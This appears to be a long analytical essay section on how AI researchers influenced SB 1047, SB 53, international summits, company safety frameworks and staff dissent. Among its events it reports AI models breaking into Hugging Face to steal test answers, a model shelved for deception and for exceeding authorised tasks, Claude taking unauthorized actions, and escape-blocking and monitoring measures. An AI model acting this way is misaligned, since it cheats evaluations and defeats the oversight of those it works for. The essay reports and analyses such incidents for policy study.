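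### Did Li persuade the governor?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought singling out the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

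Li had also attacked the threshold, and Newsom immediately asked her to help lead a group of experts on new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that she was a vocal opponent of the bill and the founder of an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. These facts suggest that she influenced him, but the message does not name her or any other researcher. She also did not share his worry about dangerous smaller models. Acting on that worry would require a law that covered more developers, while Li wanted to spare them.

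Newsom had reasons besides Li's opposition to veto the bill. The technology industry had campaigned hard against it, and he noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The order of his reasons suggests, though only weakly, that the economy mattered a great deal and that Li's opposition made the veto easier to defend.

Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement. Researchers who feared catastrophe had therefore helped get a bill through both houses of the legislature, which was more than their letters had achieved. Newsom vetoed it even though, according to Wiener's office,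 polls showed overwhelming public support.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Li led the governor's group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill and set out principles for legislators to work from. This was honest brokering by a committee, the form that Pielke thinks works best. Bengio and Lessig, who had campaigned for SB 1047, reviewed the draft, as did the Princeton sceptic Arvind Narayanan.

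On evidence, the group Li led ended up closer to Bengio than to the veto message. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that good evidence includes modelling, simulations and the history of other technologies, as well as harms already observed. A governor who accepted this could no longer reject a law just because no catastrophe had happened yet. The group also recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and an incident reporting system. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the group's report as a framework for policymakers in California and across the country.

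Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the group published anything. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the group's final report, he added transparency rules. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

The text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA names the expert group in its opening findings and repeats several of the group's principles almost word for word. The experts had listed "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments, but the legislature left out third-party evaluations when it copied the sentence.

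| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No such ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
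| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest penalty | 10 to 30 per cent of computing cost | $1 million per violation |

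SB 53 kept most of the duties to disclose but dropped those that could have stopped a release. A developer must follow its published plan and may not make misleading statements about it, but the law sets no maximum level of risk, so an honest company with a weak plan can comply. The law also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public may never see these summaries.

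This is the strongest evidence that AI researchers changed a law. The legislature named them, copied their sentences and acted soon after they published. They probably had more influence on what the law contained than on whether one passed, because Wiener already had a bill and Newsom had promised to work on another. The major developers were also already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings. Requiring them to continue added little burden, and a more demanding law might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was. Li did not get everything she wanted, since the legislature kept a threshold based on computing power, though it told a state department to review the definition every year.

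### New York and Illinois

After the veto of SB 1047, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that advises lawmakers, predicted that other states would copy the bill or do something similar. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quotes her as saying "it's not going away".

Hinton and Bengio supported New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

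Illinois revived the audit with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in 2025 that Illinois and New York were considering bills with such audits. Particular researchers are harder to credit here than in California, because legislators could copy from one another. If they did, California's defeated SB 1047 still mattered, because it included a yearly audit and passed both chambers of the legislature.

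### Bletchley and the government institutes

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech that October he quoted the statement and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. The timing and the quotation suggest that the researchers influenced him, but he had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, before the statement came out, and he wanted Britain to lead in AI. Those executives signed the statement too, so nobody can tell how much of its effect came from the scientists.

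At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no binding limits. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed. The institutes let researchers act as science arbiters inside government, although neither the British nor the American institute could block a model's release when it began.

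They also ran into the problem Lofgren and Eshoo had raised. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, describes a meeting where evaluators noted that tests do not always measure risk. They had not decided which measures to prioritise with limited money and staff, or how to share their methods without helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition attempts both arbitration and honest brokering. It mostly answers factual questions, but it also describes techniques for managing risk without telling governments which to adopt.

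Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 while chairing a report that avoids recommendations, so a reader who dislikes the campaign could reasonably wonder whether the report is impartial. The broad panel offers some protection because experts who disagree with him can contest the wording. The report recommends no legislation, so its influence on laws is, as expected, hard to see. Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from it, which suggests that people who advise lawmakers use it as a shared reference.

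Bengio had a more direct effect in Europe, where he chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models are to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). However, companies can choose whether to sign the code, and the European Commission had to approve it.

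### Scientists' own diplomacy

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together, much as Soviet and Western physicists met during the Cold War. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

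That September, after a meeting in Venice, they asked each country to set up an authority to deal with AI incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, reports that they also wanted a fund for research on verification and an international body to make states adopt minimum measures, including a register of models. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed. A later dialogue in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that deceive people or escape control. Its participants included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

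The dialogues could plausibly reach governments, because people like Fu know officials whom Western scientists would struggle to reach. Agreement among scientists from rival countries is also informative, since a Chinese scientist has little reason to help American companies keep out competitors. But the international body does not exist, and in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio were still asking for something like it.

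### Three later statements

| Statement | What the signers wanted | Signers | Closest later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Over 50,000 within weeks | A bill in Congress, not passed |
| September 2026 | Independent evaluators inside every frontier company | Over 100 AI experts | Six companies agree to hire outside auditors |
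| October 2026 | An international body to set containment standards and record failures | Over 400 scientists | Six countries promise to share alerts |

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had the broadest support. CyberScoop lists among its signers Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Dean Ball and other critics objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work, according to the Center for AI Safety. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that agreeing on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, but it has not become law, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). The bill supplied some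 of the missing details, though both sponsors are on the political left.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised a letter asking for independent experts inside every frontier company to review models, incidents, training and safeguards. The signers included Hinton and David Duvenaud, a former team leader at Anthropic, who said companies should not be "grading their own homework" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). The organisers also had an interest in the proposal, since their members could expect to do some of the evaluating.

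Eleven days after that report, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord's title does not show that officials had adopted the aim of the 2025 statement.

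The September letter is unlikely to have produced the accord in eleven days, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to admit evaluators. The longer campaign for audits is a more likely cause. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed four levels of outside verification, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deception. That month Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote independent audits. By August there was a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would judge whether companies' safety frameworks kept catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds (Fortune, 2026).

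Companies had better access to the White House than the campaigners did. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in August officials gave a select group of technology companies a preview of a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. More than two dozen organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), then had to ask for its publication in a letter. A week after the accord, Rao (2026) wrote in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that the White House had shown little interest in the growing calls for regulation. The administration seems to have accepted voluntary audits, which is less than most of the campaigners wanted.

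In an October 2026 letter, scientists called for companies to report every security incident in which an AI system escaped containment, and for the reports to become public eventually. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" with a system for reporting incidents. He did so two weeks before the letter, so he can't have got the idea from it, though Canadian researchers may have spoken to him earlier.

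On 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It commits its signatories to shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The Paris Call and Guterres's proposal both followed the scientists' letter and resemble parts of it, but they could just as well have been responses to the incidents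 that prompted the letter.

### Accidents and public opinion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident appeared to have alarmed many people inside and outside the companies. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents.

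The accident explains the timing of the autumn's agreements better than any letter. Researchers had warned about loss of control for years, yet before the accident the federal government had not persuaded six companies to accept auditors. The accident explains the agreements' content less well. The obvious remedy for a break-in is stronger containment, which the October scientists asked for. The accord's signers instead agreed to audits, which researchers and others had been promoting since before the break-in and which Illinois legislators had considered in 2025. An accident can make officials want to act quickly, and they are then likely to choose from existing proposals.

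Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing, because it was favourable long before governments acted. Most American voters in a July 2023 poll already agreed with the extinction statement. In a poll released with the superintelligence statement in October 2025, about two-thirds of American adults thought that nobody should build superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable. This support probably made it safer for politicians to regulate, but voters can agree with a proposal and still care more about prices or jobs.

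Public opinion also depends partly on what researchers do. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, and Hinton and Bengio supplied much of the available material. If voters' worry later influenced a legislator, the researchers would deserve some of the credit, even if the legislator had never read their letters.

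## Did researchers' warnings change how companies build and release models?

California's SB 53 lets companies decide how strict their published safety plans are. Researchers who thought AI could cause a catastrophe helped design the first such plans in 2023. About a dozen companies now have one, and some have delayed models over safety concerns. But Anthropic has withdrawn its firmest promise, and OpenAI has closed or split up teams it created to study the danger.

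### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking its models' capabilities to the safeguards it says it will have in place. Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons originally had four parts:

- Threshold: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
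- Test: staff and outside experts measure how much the model helps people with such tasks.
- Safeguard: the company adds programs that block dangerous requests and answers, limits who can get an exemption, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
- Response: if the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or stops training more capable models.

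Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the ones biologists use for dangerous microbes, which resemble the graded containment that the NIH required after Asilomar. In May 2025 it applied the safeguards above, which it calls ASL-3, to a new model. It could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the model crossed the threshold. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. On evidence like this, a company can easily justify an extra filter, but stopping training for months would be much harder to justify to investors.

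The framework changed what some people at Anthropic worked on. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, credits it with getting researchers and product teams to prioritize blocking requests for help with weapons. He doubts they would have got as far without it, though he is unsure whether this was the best use of their time.

### Who wrote the first ones, and why

The idea of responsible scaling policies came largely from outside the companies. ARC Evals, a non-profit team led by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes and now called METR, developed it in 2023 with Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. They expected that once a company had called a model unsafe without certain safeguards, it would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of not having them. They also hoped that legislators would later turn the voluntary rules into law. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies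 (RSPs)* (2023) calls for ways for outsiders to check that a company is keeping its commitments, and says that changes to the policy should be neither rushed nor opaque.

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, which is unusually direct evidence that researchers' ideas shaped a company's rules. In his essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger recommended such policies to people who wanted a pause. He argued that campaigners for a pause were often vague about its terms, whereas under these policies a laboratory could build a larger model only if tests showed that the laboratory was ready.

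OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework from its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT. The team graded several kinds of risk from low to critical. OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and keep developing one only if it was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Allan Dafoe helped write and introduce it. He and Stuart Russell had argued in 2016 that experts did worry about existential risk.

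Governments were also asking for these policies. Britain requested them from leading companies before the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Each company would set limits for intolerable risks, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them.

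More companies signed later, and Anthropic counted over 16 in 2025. But in early 2026, Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that only 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks. Several signers had apparently not kept the promise, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

Researchers' beliefs explain what the frameworks contained better than they explain why so many companies adopted them. Companies wanted good relations with governments, and a published policy could reassure customers. The promises were also easy to make in 2023, because no model seemed close to the most demanding thresholds.

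### How Anthropic reworded its promise to pause

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It will pause scaling or delay release if its safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | It makes no general promise to pause, and recommends the strongest safeguards to the whole industry instead |
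| June 2026 | It wants developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause |

The exception dates from METR's original proposal, which let a company continue if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk, provided the company said openly that its own work was no longer safe and pressed governments to act. Other companies wrote similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

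Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the February change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

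But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. By 2026 its leaders thought their models might reach the higher thresholds within two years, and those thresholds called for protection against theft by government hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause that could last years. Keeping the promise had become expensive, which is a commercial reason to drop it. It is also a reason for someone who cares only about safety, if they believe that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve nothing.

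Karnofsky had helped invent the frameworks and pushed for the revision for about a year, so the change is hard to describe as business overruling researchers. But he is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in the company, so his support is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

Williams and Freund, both outsiders, disliked the revision at first. They feared it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. However, it still sets its own goals and decides what to redact.

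The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving. His post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, subtitled "A Matter of Trust", says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund acknowledge that some people had understood the old policy as a binding promise and that Anthropic had not corrected them. A researcher who took a job there because of that promise had a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

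### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company worries that faster research would bring every other danger sooner and leave less time to prepare.

Anthropic's old policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A model reached the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The February revision merged these into a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to writing the affirmative case.

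With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

This resembles the threshold, but the comparison period is different and AI caused only part of the speed-up. If a typical year's progress in 2018–2024 is one unit, the threshold is two units a year. The other numbers are invented for illustration, on the assumption that AI's help accounts for three-quarters of the increase.

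- If progress in 2024–25 was 1 unit a year, it has risen to 2. AI's help added 0.75, which brings the total from AI alone to 1.75, below the threshold.
- If progress in 2024–25 was 1.2 units a year, it has risen to 2.4. AI's help added 0.9, which brings the total from AI alone to 2.1, above the threshold.

The same estimate can therefore fall on either side. It also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers go faster.

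On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Companies selling shares have to tell investors about serious risks, so lawyers may have influenced the timing as much as researchers did.

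Under the February policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, systematically testing its models' behaviour, and having at least one outside expert review its published findings. The policy does not require it to stop anything. Williams and Freund had pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because the consequences were so severe. The November statement fits their argument, because once the consequences were less severe, Anthropic admitted crossing the threshold before its current models clearly required it to.

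### Three safety teams at OpenAI

| Team | Task | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, from July 2023 | Learn within four years how to control AI much smarter than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | It was integrating the work across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | Dissolved in October 2024 | Its leader was leaving, and the staff would join other teams |
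| Preparedness, from October 2023 | Assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | Reportedly split up in July 2026 | It denies disbanding the team |

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, were senior enough to win a public promise of a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. The team had existed because prominent researchers wanted it, and OpenAI disbanded it after they left.

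According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the third team, Preparedness, and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that strong leaders for each risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that different people now handle different risks, so they disagree mainly about whether to call this a team.

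When safety specialists are spread across engineering teams, they can fix problems as they come up, whereas a central team can write warnings that nobody building the models reads. But spreading them out also means that nobody outside the company knows who is responsible for stopping a release. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to reorganise. It was preparing to sell shares, and Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". The reorganisation came weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which would normally be a reason to strengthen a central safety team, or at least to leave it alone.

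### Models that companies held back

In early August 2026, days after the reported split, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. So the slowdown did not depend on having one central team, although the thresholds the team had written may well have prompted it.

A clearer case came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

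OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited less than two months longer for a new model. Though short, the delay is good evidence that test results can stop a release at a company under heavy pressure to ship. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Businesses that let a model use company files don't want it to exceed its instructions, and a second break-in just before a share sale would have been very damaging.

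The incidents also led to security changes at both companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. The reassignments began in April, before the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't have caused all of them. As in government, incidents seem to have prompted action faster than researchers' warnings had.

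Anthropic held back a model before it had a written framework. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Dario Amodei said the company delayed the first version of Claude for about six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and a race between AI companies began despite Anthropic's delay.

### Six weeks, or three days?

Amodei is both a researcher and an executive. He joined the field in 2014 and was working on the risks of AI by 2016, well before he founded Anthropic. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compared studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

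He gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

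His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic countries would coordinate limits on the speed of development, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but the endorsements did not commit any of them to a particular speed. Two months earlier, employees of frontier companies had asked for pacing tools in an open letter.

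On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

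Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the delay would matter for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
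| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all office work: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all office work: 3.5–5 months |

The first figure is only about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days Anthropic gave up. Most of the progress continues in the meantime because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving existing models. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps each new model out of the research that would build the next one. The estimates for waiting periods assume the rule stays in force throughout the rapid advance, which Anthropic has not promised. They are also medians of very wide ranges, and the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect of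 the six-week delay.

Both descriptions of the delay can be right. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay gives up half of that lead, which is a real commercial sacrifice, but the world gains only a few days before dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to secure the model's weights, since a stolen model would be dangerous whenever it was trained. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

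Anthropic postponed training because it judged that its safeguards were not good enough, and the old framework might have produced a similar delay. But this time Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay, after the fact. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. New shareholders might have preferred no delay, although a reputation for caution could also help Anthropic win customers and recruits.

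### Why company leaders asked for binding limits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says a good practice at one company can spread to others through competition for staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. If he is right, researchers' beliefs affect companies through the job market, even when managers don't share them. This is Amodei's own account, however, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier of AI development for this to work well, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

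Amodei now wants a law as well. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve future ones. Under his proposal, the government could also block training or a release. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new level. Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. In *AI leaders beg*, published on 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the companies as begging for limits that most businesses fight.

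Anthropic cited a collective action problem in February when it dropped its promise to pause. That problem is also a reason to want limits that bind every company. Williams and Freund replied in March that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals are what they asked for, which makes the February argument look less like an excuse.

American competition law gives the companies another reason to involve the government. If rivals agree among themselves to pause, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, the risk depends on how firmly they commit, and a company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. The companies say they need a coordinated pause, which they therefore can't safely arrange without government help.

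The commercial explanation is also plausible. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a charge like Andrew Ng's in 2023. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead gains from a rule that holds everyone in place. Yet Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override most stricter state rules, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (The News International, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio responded to the suspicion about motives by saying a slowdown would "cost them financially".

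Employees' fears probably mattered too. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Chief executives need to keep these employees, even if they don't share their fears. Power in Washington was also about to shift after the elections, and companies that expect a law have good reason to help write it. Brockman had spent much of the year funding a campaign for light regulation, so his change of tone may be partly due to that campaign's poor results.

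The leaders have made these requests in essays and memos, where asking carries little risk. Their response to a bill in Congress that could stop a release, as SB 1047 could have in California, would be much better evidence of what they want.

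## What happens to researchers who disagree with their employer in public?

An employee who publishes an essay about the dangers of AI without permission may lose their job, shares in the company and the trust of colleagues, while a chief executive needs nobody's permission. Contracts forbid employees to reveal trade secrets, but the limits on criticising a product or talking to outside safety groups have mostly been a matter of custom, and several researchers learned what they were only when their employer enforced them.

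### Google and the paper on language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. That autumn they and several colleagues submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to a conference. They argued that ever larger language models consume a lot of energy, pick up prejudice from unchecked text, and write so fluently that people mistake the output for understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

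Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and agreed to a fairer review, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list that Google's diversity work was achieving nothing. In early December Google answered that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, because her message to the list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that Google fired her.

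Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that papers often went through at short notice. An employer troubled only by missing references would normally ask the authors to add them, which is a good reason to think Google disliked the paper's message. But many employers would also part with a manager who set conditions for staying and urged colleagues to abandon a company programme.

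About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff. Mitchell criticised the company publicly. In February 2021 Google fired her too, saying that she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. News reports said she had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. If so, she may have broken a security rule while trying to document something she thought was unjust. On the day it fired Mitchell, Google announced changes to how it handled papers and departures. The paper Google had tried to keep its name off came out the next month and became one of the best known in the field.

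### OpenAI's secret agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbade them to criticise the company, and few outsiders knew of it. In May 2024 Vox reported that the ban lasted for life, that signers could not mention the agreement, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, the company could also hurt former employees by leaving them out of the private sales it arranged.

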